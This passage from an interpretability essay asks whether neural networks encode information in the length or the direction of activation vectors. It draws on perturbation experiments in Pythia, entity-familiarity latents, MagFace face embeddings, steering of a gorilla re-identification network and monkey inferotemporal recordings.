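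An SAE can also separate topics without having a latent for any whole topic. A football latent, for example, scores high because it is active only for sports articles, even though it covers only part of that class. The blue key in Heist always looks the same, so it has fewer subtypes that a narrower latent could represent.

Computing the separability score for the Heist channels and latents would make the comparison more direct. The parallel rollouts already contain the data, but the four curves rise and fall together, so the score depends on whether one pools all the steps or compares the objects at each step. For example, a channel's level might go from 0 to 10 during the walk for a key and always be 0.5 higher for a gem. The two distributions would then overlap almost completely over the whole walk, even though the level is higher for the gem at every step. A high score over the whole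 walk would mean that the level identifies the object wherever the agent is. If the score were high only after subtracting each step's average, the rest of the network would also need information about the agent's position to tell a key from a gem by the level.

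## Language-model states: changing a vector's length against turning it

A single neuron's activation is one number, but the activations of many neurons form a vector with a length and a direction. A transformer carries one such vector, its hidden state, for each word or part of a word, and each block adds its output to that state. Researchers can test whether later blocks depend more on the state's length or its direction by changing each separately and comparing how much the model's performance drops.

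The comparison is fair only if both changes move the vector the same distance. Rescaling a vector of length 20 by 10% moves it a distance of 2. Turning it by 10 degrees moves it 3.5, and turning it by 90 degrees moves it 28. If the rotation does more harm, that may be because it moved the vector farther.

### Two changes of equal size

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, a preprint from February 2026, Vardhan and Teja fix the distance d and work out how much rescaling or rotation produces it. Multiplying a vector of length L by α moves it |α − 1| × L, so the factor has to be

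α = 1 ± d/L

Rotating the vector by an angle θ makes a triangle with two sides of length L and a third of length d. The law of cosines gives d² = 2L² − 2L² cos θ, so

θ = arccos(1 − d²/(2L²))

If a vector has length L = 20 and its endpoint moves a distance d = 5, rescaling changes the length to 15 or 25, and rotation turns the vector by arccos(0.96875), or 14.4 degrees. For d = 1, rescaling changes the length by 5%, and rotation turns it by 2.9 degrees.

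Vardhan and Teja applied both changes to Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 layers and states of 1,024 components. They changed the states of all words at each of eight middle layers, where the states typically have a length of 15 to 25. For rotations, they turned the states towards a random perpendicular direction, and for length changes, they chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten them. They then measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next word a lower probability, and how often the model preferred a sentence like "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs" in 200 such pairs. Without any change, the loss was 4.107 and the model preferred the correct sentence in 89.5% of pairs.

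| Distance d | Rise in loss, rescaling | Rise in loss, rotation | Verb accuracy, rescaling | Verb accuracy, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Rotating a vector raises the loss far more than rescaling it, especially over small distances. But rescaling does more harm on verbs, where it lowers accuracy by 20.4 points at d = 5, compared with 1.6 points for rotation. Vardhan and Teja conclude that length matters more for grammar.

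At d = 5, rotation raises the model's perplexity from about 61 to about 2,600, which means it predicts text very badly. Yet the model still chooses the right verb 88% of the time. This is possible because the test compares two nearly identical sentences, so damage that affects both equally cancels out.

The damage from rescaling might not cancel out between the two sentences in a pair, because the experiment randomly lengthens or shortens the states. If it makes this choice once per sentence, both sentences get the same treatment in half the pairs, and accuracy there could stay near 89.5%. In the other half, one sentence has longer states and the other has shorter ones. If that difference affects the result more than the grammar does, accuracy on those pairs would be 50%. The average would then be 69.8%, close to the reported 69.1%. The match could be a coincidence, since the preprint doesn't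 specify whether the choice is made per sentence, per layer or per word. Repeating the experiment with the same factor for both sentences in a pair would settle whether this explains the drop.

### What layer normalisation does to a longer state

Before a block in Pythia uses a state, layer normalisation standardises it. If the components of a state x have mean m and standard deviation s, the block receives

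LN(x) = g × (x − m)/s + b

where g and b are learned values for each component. Doubling x doubles both x − m and s, so LN(x) stays the same. (A small constant added to the variance makes this slightly inexact.) The block therefore computes nearly the same output F, whatever the state's length. But it adds F to the rescaled state, so the result is kx + F instead of x + F, where k is the factor.

The example shows two components of a longer vector. The state is (20, 0), and the block's output is (0, 5).

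| Factor k | Rescaled state | State after the block | Angle from the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | (15, 0) | (15, 5) | 18.4° |
| 1 | (20, 0) | (20, 5) | 14.0° |
| 1.25 | (25, 0) | (25, 5) | 11.3° |

Shortening the state gives the block's output more weight, and lengthening it gives the output less. After one block, the change in length has therefore also turned the state, by 3 or 4 degrees here. A matched rotation turns the state by 14.4 degrees at once, before the next block receives it, so it is not surprising that rotation raises the loss more.

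This makes it hard to attribute an effect to length alone, because even the damage to verbs may come from the later change in direction. Pythia also normalises the last state before computing its prediction, so the length of that state has almost no effect. Any information carried by an earlier state's length must therefore be converted into a difference in direction before it can affect the answer.

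The two changes also grow at different rates. At d = 5, the rotated states are 35.9 from their normal values at the last altered layer and 123.8 at the end of the model, compared with 12.7 and 38.9 for the rescaled states. Eight independent steps of length 5 would typically add up to 14.1, so the middle layers don't amplify the rescaling, but they amplify the rotation about two and a half times. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this difference in growth contributes to the difference in loss. It may be part of how direction matters, but it means the two changes are equal in size only where the experimenters make them.

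### Repairing one part of the damaged model

To find out how the damage spreads, Vardhan and Teja recorded some of the model's internal outputs during a normal run and inserted them into a damaged run at d = 5. In one experiment they restored the attention outputs, and in another they restored the layer normalisation outputs in the eight altered layers.

| Restored outputs | Share of rotation damage repaired | Share of rescaling damage repaired | Fall in loss after rotation | Fall in loss after rescaling |
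|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28.4% | 15.2% | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| Layer normalisation | 13.7% | 29.9% | 0.49 | 0.20 |

They interpret the percentages as evidence of two partly separate pathways, with rotation acting more through attention and rescaling more through layer normalisation. The last two columns fit this interpretation less well, because both repairs lower the loss more after rotation than after rescaling.

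The two repairs also overlap, so the experiments don't isolate two pathways. Attention in Pythia receives its input from layer normalisation, so restoring the normalised states of all words should also restore attention's outputs in the same layers. It should therefore work at least as well as restoring attention's outputs alone, but it repairs only half as much of the rotation damage. Perhaps inserting normal outputs next to a damaged state creates a mismatch.

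Vardhan and Teja explain the verb result by proposing that length encodes how deep a word is in the sentence's grammatical structure. The correlation between length and depth is 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. Rescaling cuts this correlation by 75%, and rotation cuts it by 11%. But randomly changing the lengths would weaken any correlation with length, whether or not the model uses it, and rotation preserves length by design.

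### Other models and other kinds of normalisation

The larger Pythia-1.4B gave similar results for loss. At d = 5, rotation did 24.4 times as much damage as rescaling, compared with 5.4 times in the smaller model. Restoring attention repaired 23.8% of the rotation damage and 2.0% of the rescaling damage. The replication doesn't include the verb test. The higher ratio may not mean that direction matters more in larger models, because the ratio falls as d grows, and the same d is a smaller relative change if the larger model's states are longer.

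In OPT-1.3B, which also uses layer normalisation, rotation again raised the loss more, but restoring attention helped more after rescaling than after rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the loss result reversed, and rescaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation did at d = 2. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the reversal occurs because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, which divides a state by the root mean square of its components without first subtracting their mean.

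It's not clear how it could, since RMSNorm cancels a rescaling just as layer normalisation does. Doubling the state also doubles the root mean square that RMSNorm divides it by. The reversal might instead come from using the same d in models whose states have different lengths. Shortening a state of length 20 by 2 removes a tenth of its length, but shortening a state of length 2.5 by 2 removes 80%. In the second case, the next block's output would count for five times as much as usual. The preprint gives typical lengths only for Pythia-410M. Setting d as a fraction of each state's length would remove this problem.

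In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the states of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, all of which use RMSNorm. Probes given states divided by their length did about as well as probes given the original states, while probes given only the length were close to chance. RMSNorm therefore doesn't generally lead models to store such properties in length, but this doesn't explain why TinyLlama is sensitive to rescaling.

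The matched-perturbation results also have limitations that testing more models wouldn't fix. Each result is based on five random seeds. A random rotation moves a state along 1,023 perpendicular directions at once, so typically only about 3% of the movement lies along any one of them. The test therefore measures the combined effect of many small changes, and a rotation from one meaningful direction to another could have a very different effect. Neither test involves object identity. A model could produce the right verb for "dogs" by detecting only that the subject is plural, without representing them as dogs.

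### Strengthening one contribution to a state

Changing strength alone can change which entity a model names. In 2024, *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* illustrated this with the prompt "Rome is in", where its learned multipliers switch the model from the wrong answer, "France", to "Italy". Each vector h becomes

h × (1 + βα)

where α is the learned number for that vector and β sets the strength of the whole edit. Training chooses the numbers so that β = 1 favours the correct answer, β = −1 favours the wrong one, other words keep their probabilities, and most vectors stay almost unchanged.

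This isn't evidence that length identifies the country, because strengthening one contribution to a state can turn the whole state. Suppose attention contributes (2, 0) and another part of the block contributes (0, 3), where the first component favours "Italy" and the second "France". Their sum is (2, 3), so the model outputs "France". Doubling attention's contribution turns the sum to (4, 3), and the output becomes "Italy". The countries still have separate directions, and the strength of the contributions determines which country the model outputs.

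Multipliers require far fewer learned numbers than steering vectors. For a 19-word prompt in GPT-2 XL, using one multiplier per word and layer requires 912 learned numbers, while adding a separate steering vector at each point requires 1,459,200. But multipliers were less effective in one direct comparison on GPT-2 Small. The prompts stated a false capital, such as Paris for Germany, and the edit had to switch the model from the true answer to the false one and vice versa. On a scale where 0 is perfect, multipliers scored −1.57 on new prompts and steering vectors scored −0.12. A version that calculates each multiplier from the direction of the vector it scales scored −0.30.

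The closest later work holds the angle fixed and varies only the length of the whole state. Aparin and Gaintseva replaced each state with

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)v)

Here r is the original length, s is the direction for a concept such as positive sentiment, and v is the direction of the rest of the state. The number γ sets how far the state points towards the concept, and β rescales the result. Increasing β from 0.9 to 1.2 had little effect on the concept in the output. With strong steering (γ = 0.7), however, lengthening the states reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, and the longest states gave the lowest perplexity in every test.

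The benefit of a longer state more likely comes from how later blocks add to it than from the extra room for non-concept information that Aparin and Gaintseva suggest. The proportions inside the state are the same at every length, so the next block receives the same input. But at γ = 0.7, the rest of the state has only 71% of the original length r, and setting β to 1.2 raises this to 86%. What the later blocks add in response to the unnatural state is then smaller relative to the rest of the state.

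### Recognising that a name is familiar

A direction that responds to named entities may not encode which entity is present. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE latents that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They prompted Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

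For each latent, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activate it from the share of known names that do. They then chose the latent whose lowest score across the four kinds of entity was highest, which favours latents that respond to known names of every kind. The known-entity latent is active for both LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", so it can't be used to tell the player from the song. A matching unknown-entity latent responds to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

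For each kind of entity, adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made later attention heads draw less on the name. But the added vector was about twice as long as the state it was added to. If the vector is perpendicular to the state, adding it turns the state by 63 degrees and makes it 2.2 times as long. After normalisation, the state's original contents then have only 45% of their usual strength.

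Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering and confirmed that it works. The model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. They then set the same latent to a high value within its natural range, near the 95th percentile. This raised the rate by only 1.5 points, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

They also copied the unknown-entity latent's value between matched questions about a known and an unknown entity. Over 148 pairs, the model declined 41 more of the unknown questions than of the known ones. Copying the latent's value from the unknown questions into the known ones reproduced 12% of this difference, a net change of five questions. Copying it the other way removed 7%. The latent detects unfamiliar names, but at its natural values it contributes little to whether the model declines.

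In another test, they kept the entity the same but changed its name. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points, while copying only the known-entity latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The state therefore contains whatever lets the model retrieve the facts, but this latent doesn't carry it.

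A single latent may be a poor measure of familiarity, so Che and Li also tested the average difference between states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from an unknown name reproduced 89% of the difference in declining, but replacing it with the value from a known name removed only 7%. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. The direction is therefore nearly sufficient for the behaviour in Llama but not necessary for it, while in Gemma it is more necessary than sufficient.

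A direction that detects a property can even push the model's output the wrong way. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that separates invented places, such as "Norlandia", from real ones. This direction makes refusal words less likely, and removing it leaves the model's predictions essentially unchanged.

A state's length also changes with how familiar the name is to the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted a model's wrong answers by whether they depended on the name in the question. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" depends on the name because the model has learned to associate Obama with Chicago, while an arbitrary birthplace for an unfamiliar person does not. In Llama 3 8B, name states behind wrong answers that didn't depend on the name were about 5% shorter in the middle layers than those behind correct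 answers. When the wrong answer did depend on the name, the states were almost the same length as those behind correct answers. Wrong answers that didn't depend on the name made up 94% of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 34% about those with the most.

Length therefore tracks familiarity better than truth. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a family of Polish models, where the spread of activations reveals invented athletes but not false claims about real ones. These findings don't show whether a model uses the difference in length. In Pythia-410M, a 5% change to a state of length 20 is the d = 1 case, which raised the loss by 0.009. Researchers could test this directly by lengthening the states of unfamiliar names by 5% and checking whether the model declines to answer less often.

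### Distinguishing one entity from another

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's states distinguish one entity from another, which the familiarity studies leave open. The researchers collected states for the same entity under different names and for different entities under the same name. In Llama 2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and the US state are mixed together at the input but form separate clusters by the eighth layer. Across five models, linear probes given only 20 dimensions identified the entity with a score of about 0.9 out of 1.

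This is good evidence that the models represent which entity a text is about, although the researchers used the entity labels to choose the 20 dimensions. It doesn't show whether length or direction separates the entities, because both affect the distances between states. Dividing every state by its length before looking for clusters would show how well direction alone separates them.

An experimenter could then swap the lengths of two states, giving the state for "Rome" the length of the state for an obscure French town, and vice versa. If direction identifies the place, the model should still put Rome in Italy and the town in France. Swapping the directions while keeping the lengths should make the model swap the countries. The two states need clearly different lengths to begin with, or the first swap would change too little to be informative.

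## Image and face recognition: what direction and length each carry

Face recognition systems are usually designed to identify people by direction. They turn each photo into a list of numbers called an embedding and compare only the embeddings' directions, so their success doesn't show that networks use direction for identity when they aren't required to. Length is more informative here, because some networks learn to use it for something other than identity, whether or not the training loss requires it.

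### Matching faces by angle

To compare two embeddings f and g, a face recognition system computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (f · g) / (‖f‖ × ‖g‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching components, and ‖f‖ is the length of f. If the cosine is above a threshold, the system treats the photos as showing the same person. The table compares a stored face at (3, 4) with three new photos.

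| New photo | Cosine with (3, 4) | Distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (8, 6) | 0.96 | 5.39 |
| (4, 0) | 0.60 | 4.12 |

Doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) leaves the cosine unchanged. A system that compared distances would prefer the third photo to the second.

The training loss usually builds in the same rule. ArcFace, a widely used loss, gives each person in the training set a vector called a class centre. For one photo of person y, the loss is

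L = −log [ e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) / (e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s cos θⱼ)) ]

Here θ_y is the angle between the photo's embedding and the centre for person y, and the sum covers the angles θⱼ to everyone else's centres. The usual settings are s = 64 and a margin m of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. A photo 40 degrees from the right centre is treated as 69 degrees away, so the network has to bring it much closer to that centre than to any other. The embedding's length doesn't appear in the loss.

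### MagFace: training length to track quality

Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *MagFace*, gave the unused length a job. They made the margin depend on the embedding's length a and added a second term:

L = −log [ e^(s cos(θ_y + m(a))) / (e^(s cos(θ_y + m(a))) + Σ e^(s cos θⱼ)) ] + λg(a)

g(a) = 1/a + a/110²

The margin m(a) increases linearly as the vector's length a goes from 10 to 110, so a longer vector makes the classification harder. The term g(a) falls over the same range, which reduces the loss for longer vectors. A photo close to the right centre can have a low loss even with a large margin, while a blurred photo has a lower loss if its vector stays short.

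The best length for a photo is where the two effects balance:

s × m′ × P × sin(θ_y + m(a)) = λ(1/a² − 1/110²)

P is the share of the probability that goes to the wrong people, and m′ is the slope of the margin. In one of the paper's settings, the margin rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and λ = 35. If the sine is 0.9, the best length is then about 12 when P is 1, 17 when P is 0.5 and 37 when P is 0.1. Meng and colleagues prove that, in general, the best length increases as a photo gets closer to its own centre and farther from the others, without anyone having to label photos as good or bad.

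The network learned from 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people. Test photos whose feature vectors had lengths around 15 showed no face or hardly anything at all. As length increased from 20 to 40, the faces went from turned, blurred or partly covered to frontal and clear. In one dataset, profile faces were most common near 28 and frontal faces near 34. Two photos of the same person can therefore produce vectors of quite different lengths, which would make length a poor way to identify anyone.

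To test length as a measure of quality, the researchers discarded the photos with the shortest vectors and counted how often the system failed to match two remaining photos of the same person. On three datasets, the error rate was consistently lower than with six other quality measures. This was also true when a network trained with ArcFace did the matching, so length doesn't only reflect a quirk of the MagFace network.

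Length can also help with identification when there are several photos of one person. The usual method divides each embedding by its length before adding them up, which gives every photo equal weight. Suppose a clear photo has direction (1, 0) and length 34, and a poor one has direction (0.6, 0.8) and length 17. The usual sum points 27 degrees away from the clear photo. Adding the embeddings at their full lengths reduces the angle to 17 degrees. The table shows how many genuine pairs each method accepted on IJB-C, a difficult benchmark, at two false-match rates.

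| Method | 1 false match per million | 1 false match per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 85.65% | 95.74% |
| MagFace, equal weights | 89.26% | 95.81% |
| MagFace, weighted by length | 90.24% | 95.97% |

The large gains in the first column may be imprecise, because the threshold depends on only about 15 false matches among the benchmark's roughly 15 million pairs of different people. The gains also depend on tuning. In a comparison of four margin settings on a smaller network, two did better than ArcFace at the same false-match rate and two did worse.

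### Length without the extra term

The link between length and quality depends on MagFace's loss. Meng and colleagues also trained networks with ArcFace and with an ordinary softmax loss, which scores each person by a weighted sum of the embedding's components. They compared 512 training photos for each loss.

| Loss | Does length affect the loss? | Relation between length and ease of recognition |
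|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | Yes | Almost none |
| ArcFace | No | Easy photos vary widely in length, and hard ones have a higher minimum |
| MagFace | Yes, by design | Longer vectors are closer to the right centre |

With ordinary softmax, if the scores have no added constants, the embedding's direction still determines which person scores highest. Lengthening the embedding without changing its direction only makes the network more confident. So, at least at the final step, identity can be read from direction without an angular loss.

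The ArcFace result is harder to explain. Meng and colleagues suggest that hard photos need long vectors to satisfy the fixed margin, but ArcFace's loss depends only on angles, so a longer vector can't lower it. The extra length may be a by-product of training, because a small step at right angles to a vector makes it slightly longer, and hard photos cause larger steps. Whatever the cause, length would be a misleading measure of photo quality in that network.

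Two papers from September 2026 keep MagFace's idea but don't rely on length alone, because training length to measure quality doesn't guarantee that it will do so on unfamiliar images. *Learning to Attract and Repel* warns that blur, covered faces and changes in lighting can lengthen an embedding, giving a photo of an unidentifiable person a high quality score. It limits the length to a fixed range, converts it to a score and combines that with a second score for whether the embedding makes sense as a face of that person. *AFID* applies the MagFace loss to fingermarks, the prints that investigators recover from surfaces. It finds length less reliable for fingermarks because public training data include few of them, so it adds a network trained on the ratings of ten human examiners.

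### Finding the most similar gorilla

Researchers can also steer a recognition network towards a different individual. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that recognises western lowland gorillas in photos from the wild. The network began as DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. Further training on labelled gorilla photos taught it to place photos of the same animal closer together than photos of different animals. The labels did not include sex or age.

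Linear probes could still read sex and age group from the network's activations. For gorillas that neither the network nor the probe had seen in training, the sex probe scored a random photo of a male above a random photo of a female 91% of the time. The figure for adults versus non-adults was 89%.

To see whether the network uses this information, the researchers put 80% of each gorilla's photos in a gallery and used the rest as queries. For each query, they removed that gorilla's own photos from the gallery. The network finds the five remaining photos whose embeddings have the highest cosine with the query's, and predicts the gorilla that appears most often among them, so the prediction is the other gorilla that looks most similar. The researchers then added a multiple of the probe's sex direction to the query's activations partway through the network.

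At a strength of 16, the prediction changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of queries, compared with less than 4% for random directions. The search uses the cosine, which ignores length, so the change must have come from the direction of the final embedding.

Nolting and colleagues removed the queried gorilla's own photos because they cluster so tightly that steering wouldn't work with them included. Sex therefore affects which other gorillas seem similar, but whatever identifies the individual appears to survive steering, so the experiment doesn't show that steering can turn one gorilla into another.

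The study also checked whether steering produced embeddings unlike any the network normally produces. It counted a steered query as degraded if the distance to its nearest neighbour exceeded the 99th percentile of nearest-neighbour distances among gallery embeddings. At strength 16, less than 1% of queries were degraded, compared with the 1% of gallery embeddings that exceed this limit by definition. At strength 64, nearly all queries were degraded. The age direction had a substantial effect only at strengths that also degraded many queries, so its effect is much weaker evidence that the network uses age.

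This check can detect unusual combinations of components, but it uses only the final embedding. An abnormal state in the middle of the network could still produce a normal embedding, perhaps through one of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues described. Measuring the same distances in the steered layer would be a stricter test, and it would be easy to do in Heist by comparing conv4a activations after the +4.8 offset with those from ordinary play.

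Training on gorilla identities didn't create the sex direction. Probes predicted sex about as well from DINOv3 before that training, although the best last-layer directions before and after it had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. A direction can therefore help tell individuals apart even if the identification loss didn't produce it.

### Multiplying an image classifier's activations

Face and gorilla searches discard length only at the last step. Earlier in a network, changing the length of the activations can change how the network classifies an image, even if their direction stays the same. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up the activations of a hidden layer in InceptionV1, an image classifier, for a picture of a cougar. The network then classified the picture as a cheetah.

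They attribute this to the rectifiers in later layers. Each later unit is on for some activations and off for others, and the boundaries between on and off divide the layer's activation space into regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the rest of the network computes each class's score as a fixed weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Scaling the activations moves them along a ray from zero, which can cross into a polytope with different weights and constants.

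Black and colleagues therefore expected the predicted class to change mostly where the boundaries are dense. The results only partly supported this. Boundaries were densest roughly halfway between the original activations and zero. They became sparser as the activations grew, but the class still changed often when the activations were large.

The constants in the class scores can explain why the top class changes where there are few polytope boundaries. These constants stay fixed while the rest of each score grows, so a different class can score highest even though no unit has switched on or off. The later biases in the multiplication test proposed for Heist also stay fixed in this way. Polytopes are therefore only part of the explanation, and a direction can change its meaning even within one polytope.

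One objection is that the network was never trained on such large activations. Black and colleagues agree, and conclude that a direction represents the right feature only while the activations' scale stays within some "permitted distribution". The dense boundaries may mark the lower end of this range, but nothing comparable marks the upper end. The evidence on class changes also consists of individual examples, so it doesn't show how often a moderate change in length changes the class.

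The cougar example isn't evidence that length distinguishes cougars from cheetahs. For that, pictures of cheetahs would have to produce longer activation vectors than pictures of cougars, and the classifier would have to use the difference. Swapping the typical lengths for the two animals, as proposed earlier for place names, would test this. If the predicted classes stayed the same, the change from cougar to cheetah would be a side effect of abnormally large activations.

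For the same reason, the multiplication test for Heist should use only multipliers that keep the activations within their natural range.

### Response strength and memorability

Length can carry information that a network was not trained to represent. *Population response magnitude variation in inferotemporal cortex predicts image memorability* (Jaegle, Mehrpour and colleagues, 2019) reports an example in monkeys and then in image classifiers. Earlier research on the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in the brain, had suggested that the pattern of activity across its neurons identifies an object. Many analyses divide out the overall strength of the response as irrelevant. Jaegle and colleagues proposed that this strength reflects how easy an image is to remember.

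The researchers recorded from two monkeys over 27 sessions. The monkeys saw each image twice, for at least 400 milliseconds each time, and indicated whether it was new. The researchers represented the neural response as a vector of spike counts, with one component per recorded unit (roughly, per neuron), and computed its length. They took memorability scores from a network trained to predict how well people remember images. The monkeys also tended to remember the images with higher scores.

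The correlation between vector length and memorability was 0.68, so length accounts for about 46% of the variation in memorability. The correlation was still 0.62 without images that contained faces or bodies. Average firing rate also correlated strongly with memorability, which makes sense because firing rates can't be negative, so a higher average usually means a longer vector.

The recordings can't show that direction identifies the image, though, because each vector combines responses to different images. Each session recorded only about 26 units on average and used new images, so the researchers built vectors with 707 components by combining responses to images with similar memorability scores. Each of their 107 data points combines responses to up to 27 images. This also averages out some of what is specific to each image, so the correlation for single images could be lower.

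Jaegle and colleagues ran 10,000 images, with memorability scores from human tests, through a convolutional network trained to classify objects and scenes. In every layer, length correlated more strongly with memorability than in an untrained copy with random weights, and the correlation generally increased in later layers. Two other classifiers gave similar results. Unlike MagFace, these networks weren't trained to make length meaningful, and they weren't trained to remember images either, so the stronger correlation emerged from ordinary training. But the correlations don't show that later layers use length, and classifying images doesn't require a measure of memorability.

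The finding has since held up in new recordings. *Resolving a paradox about how vision is transformed into familiarity* (Bohn, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of 0.67 for new images and 0.56 for repeated ones, using average firing rates from 623 units. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.01.

The average firing rate in the inferotemporal cortex is an ambiguous signal of whether the brain has seen an image before. Seeing an image again lowered that rate by 7.6%, but a more memorable image raises it. A moderate response could therefore mean a new image that is easy to forget or a familiar one that is easy to remember. Contrast and size also affect the strength of the response.

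Familiarity and memorability both affect the overall strength of the response, but a weighted sum can separate them if they affect some units differently. Bohn and colleagues compared a sum that weights all units equally with one trained to detect memorability, and found an angle of 51 degrees between the two sets of weights. They then tried other weightings in the same plane. The one that best predicted the monkeys' answers was 95 degrees from the memorability weights, so it detected familiarity while ignoring memorability almost completely.

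The equal weights in that study correspond to the direction of the uniform offset in Heist. If the average level of the Heist channels mixes object identity with progress through the game, a different weighting of the channels might separate the two. Researchers could look for one by recording the channels' activations for the same object at different stages of the game and for different objects at the same stage.
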